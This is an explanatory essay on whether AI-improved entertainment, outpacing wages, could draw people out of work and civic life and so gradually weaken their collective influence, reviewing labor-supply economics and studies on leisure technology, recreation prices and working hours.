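# Leisure that improves faster than work as a route to gradual human disempowerment

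## The claim and the concepts it rests on

From the early 2000s, American men in their twenties worked less than men of that age had before, and they spent much of the extra time on video games. Erik Hurst, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the pattern famous in a June 2016 graduation speech, which the university's Booth School of Business published as *Video Killed the Radio Star*. Hurst suggested that games, phones and social media had become so cheap and enjoyable that some men with poor job prospects preferred to stay at home. He said he did not yet "know for sure" that technology was the cause.

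Economists define a leisure technology as any product or service that makes an hour of free time more enjoyable or cheaper to enjoy, such as television or a video that an AI system makes to suit one viewer. If AI improves entertainment year after year while the reward for an ordinary job hardly changes, Hurst's suggestion may come to apply to many people besides young men. A further claim is that people who drift out of work and public life may lose their say over how society is run.

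### The chain

Put together, the argument has four links.

1. Entertainment improves relative to work.
2. People respond by cutting back paid work and civic participation, meaning voting, joining associations, attending meetings and following public affairs.
3. Those who cut back thereby lose income of their own, skills, bargaining power and oversight of institutions.
4. The loss is collective, and it is hard to reverse.

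Any of these can fail while the others hold. A man who gives up work at 24 to play games may have damaged his own prospects, but his choice doesn't affect the power of people in general unless a great many others do the same. The chain also includes no claim about happiness. Someone could enjoy a life of leisure and still lose influence, or be miserable in it and still vote in every election. Whether people withdraw, whether they are worse off for it and whether they lose power are separate questions, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

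The end of the chain is a case of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps rather than a sudden AI takeover. Companies serve ordinary people partly because they need their work, and governments partly because they need the taxes on it. This gives people economic leverage. A state that can do without its citizens' labor has little incentive to secure their representation, and if it can also use AI to shape opinion, citizens will find it harder to organize against it. All of this can happen even if AI systems obey their makers. The leisure version differs from the usual account in that it starts with workers choosing to work less rather than with machines replacing them.

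### Labor supply, labor demand and the value of an hour

Labor demand is how much work employers want to buy at a given wage. Labor supply is how much people are willing to work at a given wage. If a bakery buys a machine that shapes dough and stops hiring for the early shift, labor demand has fallen. If the bakery still wants someone at five in the morning at the old pay, but nobody in town will get up for it any more, labor supply has fallen. Hours worked drop in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from hours alone. Hurst was convinced that weaker demand explained part of the fall in hours among lower-skilled men, since manufacturers had replaced assembly workers with machines. He added that supply might have fallen too.

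A person who works for an hour gives up an hour of free time, and the marginal value of leisure is what that extra hour would have been worth to them. A nurse at the end of a sixty-hour week would value a free evening much more than she would in the third week of a holiday at home. People tire of some pastimes more slowly than others. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2021), the academic article that grew out of the research in Hurst's speech, defines a leisure luxury as an activity that takes a growing share of free time as total free time grows. An improvement to a leisure luxury draws people away from work more than an equal improvement to a pastime they tire of quickly.

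The reservation wage is the lowest wage at which a person will take a job. A student with little to do in August might accept café work at $12 an hour. If he has a game he loves and can play with his friends, he may hold out for $14. Hurst said that better leisure technology acts like a rise in the reservation wage.

Other things besides better leisure raise the reservation wage, which makes the effect of leisure hard to measure. Free board with one's parents raises it, and so does the hope of a better offer. *The firm and its employees*, a chapter of CORE Econ's online economics textbook, gives the example of Maria, for whom being unemployed is worth the equivalent of $6 an hour. She turns down any job that pays less than $8.15, because she does better to wait for an offer closer to what other firms pay. A young man who refuses a job may also be waiting for a better offer, even if he spends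 the wait on screen entertainment.

A raise affects how much people work in two opposing ways. It makes a worker richer, and richer people tend to buy more free time (the income effect). It also makes each free hour cost more in lost pay, which is a reason to work more (the substitution effect). CORE Econ's *Income and substitution effects on hours of work and free time* gives the example of a student with a 70-day summer break who can work in a shop for $90 a day. If she takes *d* days off, she has *c* = 90(70 − *d*) dollars to spend, and she chooses 34 days off. A gift of $1,000 would raise that to about 39, which is purely an income effect because a day off still costs her $90. If instead she finds a job at $130 a day, the income effect alone would raise her days off from 34 to 41.5, but the substitution effect lowers them by 11.5, so she takes 30 days off and works more than she first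 planned. A student with different preferences might have worked less after the same raise.

Better entertainment makes a day off worth more, while the wages lost by taking it stay the same. Aguiar and colleagues show that if the marginal value of leisure rises by some percentage, a worker who can choose her hours responds as she would to a pay cut of the same percentage, provided that the value she puts on extra wealth does not change. Economists can therefore measure improvements in video games and changes in wages in the same units.

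### Keynes's forecast of a life of leisure

The best-known prediction of mass leisure relied on the income effect. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes forecast that within a hundred years living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. Meeting people's basic needs would take little effort. They would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, largely because most would be discontented with no work at all. Keynes also expected a temporary phase of "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it.

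The worry here is that free time may become so amusing that people neglect everything else. Keynes feared nearly the opposite, that people would be bored. He wrote that no country could look forward to the age of leisure "without a dread", and he pointed to the wives of well-to-do men, who no longer had to cook and clean and could find nothing more amusing to do.

Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, compared Keynes's forecast with British data. Keynes was right about growth, since output per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level, but wrong about the working week. Men's annual hours fell by more than a quarter but remained far above the 780 that a fifteen-hour week implies. Crafts also calculates that a 20-year-old man in 2011 could expect 58 percent more hours of leisure and housework over his lifetime than one in 1931, which is more than Keynes would have predicted,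 and that 69 percent of the gain comes in retirement.

Retirement on a pension is already a large withdrawal from paid work, and retired people do not seem to have lost their influence over the state as a result. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July, the economist Cowen (2026) complains that British voters love a pension guarantee he considers a terrible idea. But pensioners worked first, and so built up claims that someone who never starts a career will not have.

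Opinions differ on whether AI will bring the short working week Keynes predicted. According to the Financial Times' *Are we about to enter an age of leisure?*, the expectation that AI will greatly increase free time was part of the rationale for a $55 billion takeover of the video games company Electronic Arts. Cowen expects more leisure eventually, but thinks it will come late. He argues that, for now, the rewards for learning to use AI early are so high that the substitution effect dominates and people work harder. He applies this even to dog trainers, but his main evidence is his own schedule, and a warehouse worker may not face the same incentive.

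### Why "faster than work" matters

A person takes a job when the wage at least equals their reservation wage. The decision depends on the gap between the two, so better leisure alone doesn't show that people will turn down work. A student who wants at least $14 an hour to leave his game will stay home if cafés pay $13, but he will go to work if they pay $16, even though the game is just as good.

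Aguiar and colleagues make the same point with history. Television improved rapidly in the 1970s and 1980s, but labor demand was also rising, so this need not have reduced employment. In the 2000s, wages grew slowly while leisure technology advanced fast. They add that better leisure matters more for employment when many workers earn close to their reservation wage, which is why the case began with lower-skilled young men. A surgeon may like the same games just as much but keeps working because staying home would cost her a surgeon's pay.

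The gap is also a reason to be careful with long-run figures on working time. American hourly earnings rose more than sixfold during the twentieth century, and annual hours of work fell by a little more than one-third, according to CORE Econ's *Would you work fewer hours if your hourly wage doubled?*. CORE Econ's *Explaining our working hours* attributes the fall to the income effect outweighing the substitution effect, meaning that people had become rich enough to want more time off. Cinema, radio and television are not part of that explanation. They may have contributed, but falling hours alone cannot show that they did. The two explanations have opposite implications for power, because people who work less because their pay has multiplied have more money than before, while those who work less because games have improved and pay has stood still have less.

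Work also has rewards besides pay, such as standing, company and the prospect of promotion, and these are harder to track than pay. A job could become less attractive than entertainment even if the wage stayed the same, because it no longer offered a chance of promotion.

### Pushed out or choosing to leave

Displacement occurs when employers stop buying a person's work because a machine does it more cheaply. In voluntary withdrawal, the job is still there, but the person would rather not do it. Total working hours do not show which has occurred. Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026) quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok's calculation that 40 percent unemployment and a three-day week for everyone come to the same number of working hours. Tabarrok was discussing how society shares the gains from AI, and the sharing matters a good deal for power, because everyone keeps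 a wage and a trade on a three-day week, while two in five people have neither under 40 percent unemployment.

Wages offer some evidence about whether hours fell because employers wanted less labor or because workers wanted less work. Pay and hours tend to fall together when employers want less labor, whereas pay tends to hold up when workers want less work, because employers have to bid for those who remain. In a preliminary draft of the article on young men, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2016) reported that hours had fallen too far for wage trends to explain, given standard values of the labor supply elasticity, which is the percentage change in hours worked when the reward for work changes by one percent. That is a reason to suspect a change in labor supply, but employers short of orders often stop hiring before they cut pay, so weak demand for labor can also reduce hours before wages fall.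 The result also doesn't distinguish games from other causes, such as parents willing to house a grown son.

One of these causes can also lead to the other. A man who loses his job in a recession might spend his free time on a game, get good at it, and no longer much want a job when jobs return. Aguiar and colleagues raise this possibility, although they attribute most of the fall in young men's hours during the 2007–2009 recession to factors other than gaming, such as weak labor demand. They acknowledge that their data do not show whether gaming is habit-forming.

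Whether people leave work because AI displaces them or because leisure has improved matters a lot for disempowerment. If AI comes to do nearly every job for less than a person could live on, human labor loses its leverage whether or not anyone enjoys staying at home. Entertainment would then add little to the economic half of the argument, though it might still keep people out of politics. Leisure can make people economically irrelevant only if there is a period when employers still want human workers and the workers turn them down. Displaced workers also have much more reason to organize and make demands than people who left contentedly.

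### Which evidence bears on which link

Price and wage records can help show whether entertainment is improving faster than work, but they have to cover both, since a fall in the price of games is only half of the comparison. Time diaries, in which people record how they spent a day, and natural experiments can help show whether people then work less. Natural experiments use an accident of timing or place, such as the year a television station opened, in place of random assignment. Diaries show that gaming rose as work fell, but they cannot by themselves show which caused which. Natural experiments are much better evidence of cause, but the best-known ones concern older technologies, so applying their results requires an argument that AI-made entertainment will have the same effects. Economic models help turn a change in how people spend free time into a predicted change in hours of work,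 but they rely on assumptions about people's preferences. Early observation of people who use AI gives more direct evidence on both questions, but covers a very short period.

Hurst reported that lower-skilled young men described themselves as happier in 2014 than such men had in the early 2000s, although fewer of them had jobs. This fits the idea that the men had partly chosen their situation, but measures of well-being do not show whether people have kept any influence.

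Hurst feared that men who spend their twenties out of work would reach their thirties without the skills that jobs teach, often just as they start families they need to support. Researchers can test this with records of later earnings, and can use studies of voting and community life to test whether entertainment draws people away from public affairs. No society has yet lost its collective influence through such withdrawal, so the case for that last link has to rest on historical comparison and on reasoning about why governments answer to their citizens.

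## How economic models link better leisure to less work

### Time as an ingredient

An evening of free entertainment still costs what the person could have earned by working instead. *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (Becker, 1965) builds a theory of free time on this observation. It describes the household as a "small factory" that combines time with market goods to make the things people enjoy. Seeing a play, for example, takes actors, a script, a theatre and the playgoer's evening. The full cost of an activity is the money spent on it plus the earnings given up to do it.

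Suppose someone could earn $20 an hour. Counting the wages she gives up, a three-hour play with a $40 ticket costs her $100, and three hours of free video cost her $60. If her pay doubles, the play costs $160 and the video $120. The video's cost doubles because it consists entirely of forgone wages, while the play's rises by only 60 percent. In Becker's theory, the substitution effect works through this change in relative prices. Higher pay shifts people from pastimes that take a lot of time toward ones that cost mostly money, which leaves more hours for work. Becker held that one cannot tell from theory alone whether this outweighs the income effect.

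*The Harried Leisure Class* (1970), by the economist Staffan Linder, is a book-length argument based on the substitution effect. Alex Tabarrok restates the argument in an essay that the blog Conversable Economist quotes at length. As wages rise, people give up more pay for each hour of free time, so they ration it. They keep to-do lists, eat fast food, watch television on demand instead of going to concerts, and do two things at once. On this view, economic growth makes people hurried rather than leading them to drift out of work because their leisure is so pleasant. Some of the evidence is slight (an Amazon search for "time management" gives more than 10,000 results), and Tabarrok concedes that people have taken more leisure over time. He also notes that passive leisure such as television has become more concentrated among people with lower incomes. Becker's arithmetic would suggest this,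 since low earners give up the least pay for an hour of television.

The pressure to hurry that Linder describes comes from rising pay, so workers whose pay is flat don't feel it. Those workers are the main concern of the withdrawal story, and his argument gives no reason to worry less about them. Among the well paid, the pressure may even harm civic life, because activities such as a two-hour council meeting take a lot of time.

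### When a better pastime makes a free hour worth more

Becker's theory does not tell us how far an improvement in one particular pastime will pull people away from work. Aguiar and colleagues derive an answer. In their model, a person who can choose her hours keeps working until

value of another free hour = wage × value of an extra dollar.

If the left side is larger, she gains by working less. If the right side is larger, she gains by working more.

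In the model, improving a pastime makes each hour spent on it count as more time. After a 10 percent improvement, an hour of a video game gives as much enjoyment as 66 minutes of the old version did. This has two opposing effects on the value of one more free hour. Each extra minute of play is more enjoyable, but the player has also had more enjoyment already, so she is closer to having had enough. Whether another free hour becomes more or less valuable depends on how quickly she tires of the game and of free time in general.

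Aguiar and colleagues put the two effects into one expression. If total free time stays the same, a 1 percent improvement in a pastime changes the marginal value of leisure by

*s*(*βε* − 1)/*ε* percent.

Here *s* is the share of free time that goes to the pastime. *β* is the percentage by which time spent on the pastime grows when total free time grows by 1 percent, so *β* is above one for a leisure luxury. *ε* is the percentage by which a person cuts her free time when each hour of it becomes 1 percent more expensive. Someone with a high *ε* tires of leisure slowly and doesn't much mind having a bit more or less of it.

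Suppose a woman has 100 hours a week to divide between work and leisure, and works 40 of them. She spends a tenth of her free time on a game (*s* = 0.1), her *β* for the game is 2, and her *ε* is 1. The expression then equals 0.1, so a 10 percent improvement in the game makes a free hour worth 1 percent more to her. She responds as she would to a 1 percent pay cut, by taking about 36 more minutes of free time a week.

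If the pastime instead has a *β* of 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the expression becomes −0.05, and the same 10 percent improvement makes a free hour worth 0.5 percent less. She takes 18 minutes less free time and works more. This happens whenever *βε* is below one. A better mattress, for example, might let her wake rested after seven hours instead of seven and a half, leaving her half an hour she has little use for. A service that condenses the evening's news into five minutes could have the same effect on someone who only wanted to know what had happened.

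So the claim that better leisure reduces work holds only for pastimes where *βε* is greater than 1. Gaming and recreational computing among young men easily meet this condition, with an estimated *β* of about 2.5 and an *ε* of about 1.2. The claim is much less certain for entertainment in general, because the values of *β* for all pastimes, weighted by the time people spend on them, must average 1. If every pastime improved by the same percentage, each 1 percent improvement would raise the value of a free hour by (*ε* − 1)/*ε* percent. With an *ε* of 1.2, a 10 percent improvement in all leisure would raise that value by only 1.7 percent, and with an *ε* below 1 it would lead people to work more. AI's effect on working hours may therefore depend on whether it mostly improves pastimes with a high *β*.

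Many workers cannot cut 36 minutes from their week because their employer offers only full-time jobs. For them, a 1 percent rise in the value of free time raises the reservation wage, the lowest wage they would accept, by about 1 percent. Nearly everyone keeps working the same hours, but the few whose wage was within 1 percent of their reservation wage quit. The average fall in hours may therefore be small even though some people have stopped working entirely.

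Those who stay in full-time jobs may still play more, but they have to take the time from something else they do outside work, such as watching television, sleeping or taking part in the residents' association. Aguiar and colleagues do not apply their model to civic life, but under it better entertainment can crowd out unpaid public activity without any change in working hours.

The model rests on some strong assumptions. It assumes that pastimes compete for time but are not otherwise substitutes, so an evening of gaming does not reduce the appetite for television in particular. Aguiar and colleagues also count any shift in average tastes as an improvement in technology. If young men came to like games more because their friends all played, the change would appear in the model as better games. Finally, they hold the value of an extra dollar fixed, which removes the income effect.

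### Wage growth against better leisure

A hypothetical worker, Dana, illustrates the income effect. Dana earns $20 an hour for 40 hours a week and has no other income. Each year, AI-made games and videos raise the value Dana puts on a free hour by 1 percent. Dana cuts hours by 0.5 percent for every 1 percent that the value of a free hour rises relative to the value of an hour's pay (a Frisch elasticity of 0.5). Each 1 percent rise in Dana's income makes an extra dollar worth 0.5 percent less to Dana.

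If pay stays flat for ten years, Dana's working time falls to 38.4 hours. It would have fallen slightly further, to 38.1 hours, if a dollar had kept the same value to Dana. But working less makes Dana poorer, so each dollar matters more, and this slows the withdrawal from work. Aguiar and colleagues expect the same effect to reduce their own estimate somewhat if gaming greatly lowers young men's lifetime earnings.

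If pay grows by 2 percent a year, it reaches $24.38 after ten years. At unchanged hours, Dana's income also grows by 2 percent a year, so an extra dollar is worth 1 percent less to Dana each year. An hour's pay is then worth 1 percent more each year. The value of a free hour grows at the same rate, so Dana still works 40 hours. Pay had to grow twice as fast as the value of leisure to keep Dana's hours at 40.

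With a stronger income effect, wage growth no longer helps. The table gives Dana's weekly hours after ten years.

| Fall in the value of a dollar for each 1% more income | Pay flat, leisure improving | Pay up 2% a year, leisure improving | Pay up 2% a year, leisure unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 38.4 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| 1% | 38.7 | 38.7 | 40.0 |
| 1.5% | 38.9 | 37.8 | 38.9 |

In the middle row, the income and substitution effects cancel, so no raise will keep Dana at 40 hours once leisure starts to improve. In the bottom row, a raise makes her hours fall faster. Higher pay can offset the pull of better entertainment only in the top row, where the substitution effect is stronger. Entertainment therefore doesn't always have to improve "faster than work" before people work less. If the income effect is at least as strong as the substitution effect, they will cut their hours however fast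 wages grow. Rising wages will still leave them much better off. In the middle row, Dana takes home about $943 a week with rising pay and $774 without it.

### Free entertainment and slower growth

In these examples, leisure improves without anyone having to invent or pay for anything. *Leisure-Enhancing Technological Change* (Rachel, 2022) models who makes the improvements and what the rest of the economy loses as a result. Łukasz Rachel, an economist at University College London, has written several drafts of the paper, and the core of the model is much the same in the two from 2022.

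In Rachel's model, firms want to be better known than their rivals. A shampoo maker sells more if it advertises more than the average shampoo maker. Since every firm has this incentive, they all advertise equally and none gains an advantage, but their advertising creates demand for people's attention. Platforms, such as television channels and social media companies, meet that demand by hiring workers to invent entertainment, giving it away, and selling the attention it attracts to advertisers. It makes sense to give the entertainment away because an extra viewer costs nothing to serve. In the November draft, rivals can also copy any existing entertainment, so nobody could charge for it. The business is profitable only once the economy has grown large enough, which Rachel dates to about 1950, when American households began buying televisions in large numbers.

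As the range of free entertainment grows, people work less. Rachel writes a person's well-being at any moment as

log *c* + *M*^*ζ*(1 − *h*),

where *c* is consumption, *M* is the range of free leisure products, *h* is the share of time spent at work, and *ζ* measures how strongly new products add to the enjoyment of free time. Once people take any of this leisure at all, hours fall by *ζ* percent for each 1 percent rise in *M*. Rachel sets *ζ* at about a third, so a doubling of *M* cuts hours by 21 percent. Wages have dropped out, because this formula puts everyone in the middle row of Dana's table. *Cheap Thrills*, by Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023), allows for trends in wages too and attributes much of the fall in hours to cheaper recreation.

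The formula also assumes that better entertainment means less work. In the March draft, Rachel restricts people's preferences so that better leisure always raises the time they spend on it, which excludes the cases where *βε* is below one. The model therefore cannot be evidence that better leisure reduces work, but it does describe the consequences of that reduction.

Fewer hours at work means fewer hours of research. In Rachel's model new ideas come from human research time, and they get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so steady progress takes an ever larger supply of researcher-hours. In the long run,

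productivity growth = (population growth + growth in hours per person)/(1 − *φ*),

where *φ* measures how much existing knowledge helps in finding more. Rachel sets population growth at 1 percent a year and *φ* at 0.5. With constant hours, productivity grows by 1/0.5 = 2 percent a year. If hours per person shrink by 0.4 percent a year, it grows by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 percent. Consumption per person suffers twice, from slower progress and from shorter hours, and its growth drops from 2 percent to 0.8.

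Platforms also harm research in two more direct ways. They hire people who would otherwise have worked on ordinary inventions, and they take part of other firms' revenue through advertising, which makes ordinary inventions less profitable. In the March draft, the share of workers in ordinary research falls from 4 percent to 2.5 percent, while platforms employ 1.5 percent. These shifts make the economy permanently smaller than it would otherwise be, but in this kind of model they do not change its long-run growth rate.

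Rachel calculates that free leisure could account for around half of the slowdown in productivity growth since 1950, although producing it costs under 1 percent of output. The model also reproduces the long decline in working hours of about 0.4 percent a year, but I would not count that as a success, since Rachel states in the November draft that the parameter *ζ* was set to match it. In the March draft, Rachel instead justified the equivalent number by comparison with how readily buyers switch between imported varieties of goods such as cars and clothes, which is quite different from how people choose between television channels.

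The growth loss also depends on new ideas coming from the hours people work. If AI systems do more of the research, people can work less without slowing progress as much, but they would also become less necessary to society.

### From "worse-off" to "inefficient"

The two 2022 drafts differ most on whether this is bad. The abstract of the March draft states that free products leave societies "persistently worse-off". The November abstract omits this claim and says only that the amount of research devoted to leisure is inefficient.

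The March result comes from a comparison with a world in which free leisure technology never appeared. People lose consumption because growth slows, but they enjoy their free time more. Rachel's rough calculation assumes that growth slows at once. After fifty years, consumption per person would be 45 percent lower than without the technology, and better leisure would make up for a little over a third of the resulting loss in well-being. According to Rachel, the loss keeps growing faster than the gain for about 275 years. By the same formula, people would not break even for roughly 475 years.

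Each person in the model is right to take the free entertainment and work a little less, since one person's hours have no noticeable effect on the progress of knowledge. The harm comes when everyone does so, because knowledge then advances more slowly. Rachel finds that if productivity growth did not depend on how much people work, the gain from better leisure would always exceed the loss. So the "worse-off" result depends on the effect on research.

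In November, Rachel compares the market with the choices of an ideal planner who cares only about people's well-being. The market does worse because platforms supply as much entertainment as advertisers will pay for, regardless of how much viewers enjoy it. The result could be too much entertainment or too little. Rachel finds that there is too much only within a narrow range of preferences, in which people hardly care about the products, and concludes that too little is more likely. Subscriptions would solve the problem if nobody could copy the products, platforms had no advertising income and ordinary firms had no market power.

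In the long run, hours worked fall and productivity growth slows at the same rates under the planner as in the market. The planner could halt leisure research but continues it, and so must consider the entertainment worth the slower growth. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that free leisure makes societies worse off, and the difference comes largely from the preferences Rachel assumes. For the comparison with the planner, he assumes that people benefit directly from a wider range of entertainment, and that this benefit is large enough to make a wider range a good thing. Neither draft measures the size of the benefit.

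Rachel's position had changed before. In a VoxEU column, Rachel (2019) wrote that it was unclear whether there was too much free leisure or too little. Rachel (2020) then introduced the "worse-off" claim in a draft for the academic job market. The model's mechanism and its prediction that people work less stayed the same, but its welfare conclusion changed so much that the model is weak support for any view on whether people lose out.

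Greenwood, Ma and Yorukoglu (2025) offer a more optimistic model of entertainment paid for by advertising. *You Will* treats advertising as information that affects price competition, whereas Rachel treats it as a contest in which firms' efforts cancel out. It also finds that the market provides too little free media if consumers value it. It finds too much traditional advertising, because much of it reaches people who are unlikely to buy, while firms can direct digital advertising at likely customers. The working-paper version calculates that digital advertising has raised welfare significantly, with better-off consumers paying a disproportionate share of the cost. The best possible set of taxes and subsidies would add much less welfare than digital advertising already has. Both models therefore find that advertising pays for too little entertainment, although people worried about distraction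 might expect it to pay for too much.

### Habit, boredom and averages

None of these calculations allows for habit. In the model of Aguiar and colleagues, how much someone enjoys a game today does not depend on how much they played last year. The model therefore omits the case of a man who gets good at a game during a recession and no longer wants a job afterwards. Including habit would make the withdrawal from work harder to reverse than these calculations imply, although someone who foresaw the habit would take it into account before starting, as one might with a drug or a musical instrument.

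Rachel's model assumes that people benefit from what they choose to use. In the March draft, Rachel mentions growing evidence that heavy use of some leisure technologies is associated with depression, anxiety and poor sleep, and expects that adding habit and addiction to the model would only strengthen the finding that people end up worse off. The November draft's conclusion that there is probably too little free entertainment seems to depend most on this assumption, because if part of the demand for a product is compulsion, the hours people spend on it are a poor guide to what it is worth to them.

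In the simplest version of Rachel's model, the tenth free hour of the day is as good as the first, so only the need for money slows the decline in working hours. The model leaves out Keynes's worry that people would not know what to do with themselves. If people do tire of free time, however good the entertainment, working hours should fall more slowly than Rachel's formula implies.

The model also has only one kind of household, so it cannot show whether everyone works a shorter week or a minority has stopped working. Rachel suspects that free entertainment matters most to poorer households but leaves the question to later research.

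## A century of falling recreation prices and working hours

Prices are the longest record of how entertainment has improved. Kopytov and colleagues joined several official series into an index of US recreation prices, which covers books, toys, pets, televisions and concert tickets, among other things. The index has fallen by about 0.75 percent a year relative to overall consumer prices since 1900, or 60 percent in all. Some prices fell much further. A television costs about a thousandth of what one of the same quality cost in the 1950s. But the category that includes admissions, lessons and club memberships has become about 20 percent more expensive since 1980.

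Over the same period, by their measure, real hourly pay rose tenfold. An hour's pay therefore buys about 25 times as much recreation as it did in 1900, mostly because pay rose. By price, entertainment did not improve faster than work over the whole century. It has done so for many American men since 1979, because men's median weekly earnings have hardly changed while recreation prices have kept falling by 0.7 percent a year.

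The index leaves out anything people do not pay for, such as video sites funded by advertising, so it probably understates how much leisure has improved. It would also miss any free AI-made entertainment.

### What cheaper recreation does to hours

Recreation prices fell in all 42 countries that Kopytov and colleagues studied, by 1.48 percent a year on average. Hours per worker fell in 39 of the countries and hours per person in 33. Since pay rose nearly everywhere too, Kopytov and colleagues ask whether hours fell faster in the countries where recreation prices fell faster. They estimate

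growth in hours = *a* + (*η* − 1) × growth in pay + *τ* × growth in recreation prices.

The term *η* − 1 is negative if the income effect outweighs the substitution effect. *τ* measures how strongly cheaper recreation draws people away from work, and *a* captures other influences on hours that were common to all the countries. Averaged over two measures of pay, *η* − 1 is −0.44 and *τ* is 0.24. So if recreation prices fall one percentage point a year faster, hours per person grow about 0.25 points a year more slowly.

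In their model, a household that faces a 1 percent fall in recreation prices buys 0.75 percent more recreation, works 0.25 percent less and buys 0.25 percent less of everything else. This response is large because Americans spend only about 7 percent of their budgets on recreation, so the price cut saves them about 0.07 percent of their budgets. The estimate makes sense only if the value of recreation goods depends heavily on having free time. A streaming subscription, for example, is worth little to someone who is rarely at home to watch it.

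The table applies a *τ* of 0.25 to a 35-hour week over thirty years, with pay and everything else unchanged.

| Yearly fall in real recreation prices | Prices after 30 years | Weekly hours after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75% (United States since 1900) | 20% lower | 33.1 |
| 1% | 26% lower | 32.5 |
| 1.48% (42-country average) | 36% lower | 31.3 |
| 3.56% (Costa Rica since 1995, the fastest) | 66% lower | 26.8 |

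Recreation prices falling at the American pace shorten the working week by about two hours in a generation. A much faster fall would shorten it more, but no country's record shows whether *τ* would then stay the same. The formula also doesn't work for entertainment that becomes free, because at a price of zero it implies that nobody works.

### How firm the estimate is

Kopytov and colleagues compare the effects of recreation prices and pay on working hours by multiplying each coefficient by the average trend in that variable. Pay grew by 2.45 percent a year, which should have lowered hours by 1.08 percent annually. Cheaper recreation should have lowered them by another 0.36 percent. The researchers conclude that cheaper recreation was about a third as important as the income effect.

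Together the two effects would cut hours per person by about 1.4 percent a year, but hours fell by only 0.32 percent a year. The constant *a* makes up the difference. At a little over 1 percent a year, it alone would raise hours by about 40 percent in thirty years. Kopytov and colleagues point to women's entry into paid work, which certainly raised hours. But most of the price series start in the 1990s, and it is hard to believe that women's entry had so large an effect after that. The "third" is therefore a ratio between two estimated effects whose sum is more than four times the actual decline. The abstract of the published article says that cheaper recreation can explain "a large fraction" of the decline in hours, but in the average country its estimated effect is larger than the whole decline.

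The estimate of *τ* also varies with choices that have little to do with leisure. It drops to between 0.14 and 0.17 after accounting for cheaper household appliances, which free people from housework. It drops to between 0.13 and 0.15 when the data include the recession years 2008 and 2009, originally excluded as outliers, and the 0.13 estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

A simpler regression of hours on pay and recreation prices gives a *τ* of about 0.23, but explains only 11 percent of the variation between countries. Bulgaria and Cyprus, whose records both begin in the mid-1990s, do not fit the theory. Pay rose faster and recreation prices fell faster in Bulgaria than in Cyprus, so Bulgarian hours should have fallen more. Instead, hours per person grew by 0.66 percent a year in Bulgaria and fell by 0.95 percent a year in Cyprus. This one pair is weak evidence against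 the theory, since Bulgaria was also recovering from the end of its planned economy, but with 89 percent of the variation unexplained, there must be many similar pairs.

A study of individual workers points to a similar but smaller effect. Innovations Report's *Study* summarizes a 2007 article in which the economist Jorge Gonzalez-Chapela matched data on American workers to recreation prices in their metropolitan areas. Full-time male workers aged 25 to 54 worked 3.2 more hours a year for each 1 percent rise in recreation prices, or about 0.16 percent of a 2,000-hour year. If *τ* were 0.16, thirty years of prices falling by 1 percent a year would shorten a 35-hour week by about an hour and a half.

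### A quarter or 7 percent

Kopytov and colleagues report that John Owen, who compiled the early price data, attributed a quarter of the fall in American working hours between 1900 and 1961 to cheaper recreation and three quarters to rising wages. They found the same split themselves, although they used mostly later data from many countries.

In *Trends in hours*, Vandenbroucke (2009) attributes only 7 percent of the decline in working hours between 1900 and 1950 to cheaper leisure goods. His model accounts for 82 percent of the decline overall. The different period is unlikely to be the main reason his estimate differs from Owen's. Owen estimated the effect from how prices and hours had moved, whereas Vandenbroucke built a model economy, chose its parameters to fit the United States in 1900, and then let wages and prices change as they did historically.

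*A Model of the Trends in Hours* (Vandenbroucke, 2006), an unfinished draft, shows how such a model can give recreation almost no role. In the model, households in 1900 work 58 hours a week and spend 3 percent of their budgets on leisure goods. By 1950 those goods are 35 percent cheaper and output has more than doubled. The model predicts a 46-hour week for 1950, while the actual week was 41 hours. With leisure goods kept at their 1900 price, it predicts 45 hours, so cheaper recreation appears to have lengthened the week slightly. Vandenbroucke attributes the weak effect to the small share of spending that goes to leisure goods. A 35 percent discount on 3 percent of a budget saves a family about 1 percent, whereas real wages tripled.

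The small share can't be the whole explanation, since Kopytov and colleagues find a sizable effect with a share of only 6 or 7 percent. The more important difference is whether leisure goods and free time are complements or substitutes. A cheaper radio gives people a reason to work less if it makes a free evening more worthwhile (a complement), but it may not if it replaces free time (a substitute). Owen found strong evidence that they are complements. Vandenbroucke estimates in his draft that they are mild substitutes, but he does so by fitting his model to spending and hours in 1900, without observing how anyone responded to a change in price.

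Vandenbroucke described the contribution of leisure prices as "large" in *Trend in Hours* (2005), negligible in the 2006 draft, and 7 percent in the published article, although all three covered the same subject and half-century. A modeler can evidently get almost any modest share by changing how the model combines goods and time. Regressions, by contrast, attribute to recreation prices the effects of anything else that changed along with them. I trust the estimate of a quarter somewhat more than the 7 percent as a description of how people respond, but neither is precise enough to support a forecast.

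### Why less-educated Americans gained more leisure

Between 1965 and 1985, American college graduates and people with no more than a high school diploma cut their working hours by almost the same amount. After that the less educated worked less and less relative to graduates, although their pay grew more slowly. If the income effect dominates, the graduates' larger raises should have led them to cut their hours more than the less educated did.

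Kopytov and colleagues look for the answer in what each group buys. In the 1980s, young people without a high school diploma spent an unusually large part of their recreation budget on audio and video equipment, whose real price has since fallen by 60 percent. Older people with postgraduate education spent more on admissions, lessons and memberships. Between 1990 and the mid-2010s, the recreation the first group bought became 42 percent cheaper, compared with 26 percent for the second.

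A simple comparison of prices and hours could mislead. A man who loses his job may give up the gym and watch television instead. His hours have fallen and the things he buys are now the ones getting cheaper, but cheap television did not cause him to lose his job. Kopytov and colleagues therefore use an instrument, a source of price changes that should be related to hours only through prices. They take each group's spending pattern from 1980–88 and apply later national price changes to it, so what the man buys after losing his job does not affect the measured price.

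Pay also needs an instrument, because people wanting to work less may itself raise a town's wages. Kopytov and colleagues therefore predict pay for each group in each area from the group's 1980 mix of industries and national pay changes in those industries. They assign a town's steelworkers the national pay growth of steelworkers, regardless of any change in how much local people want to work.

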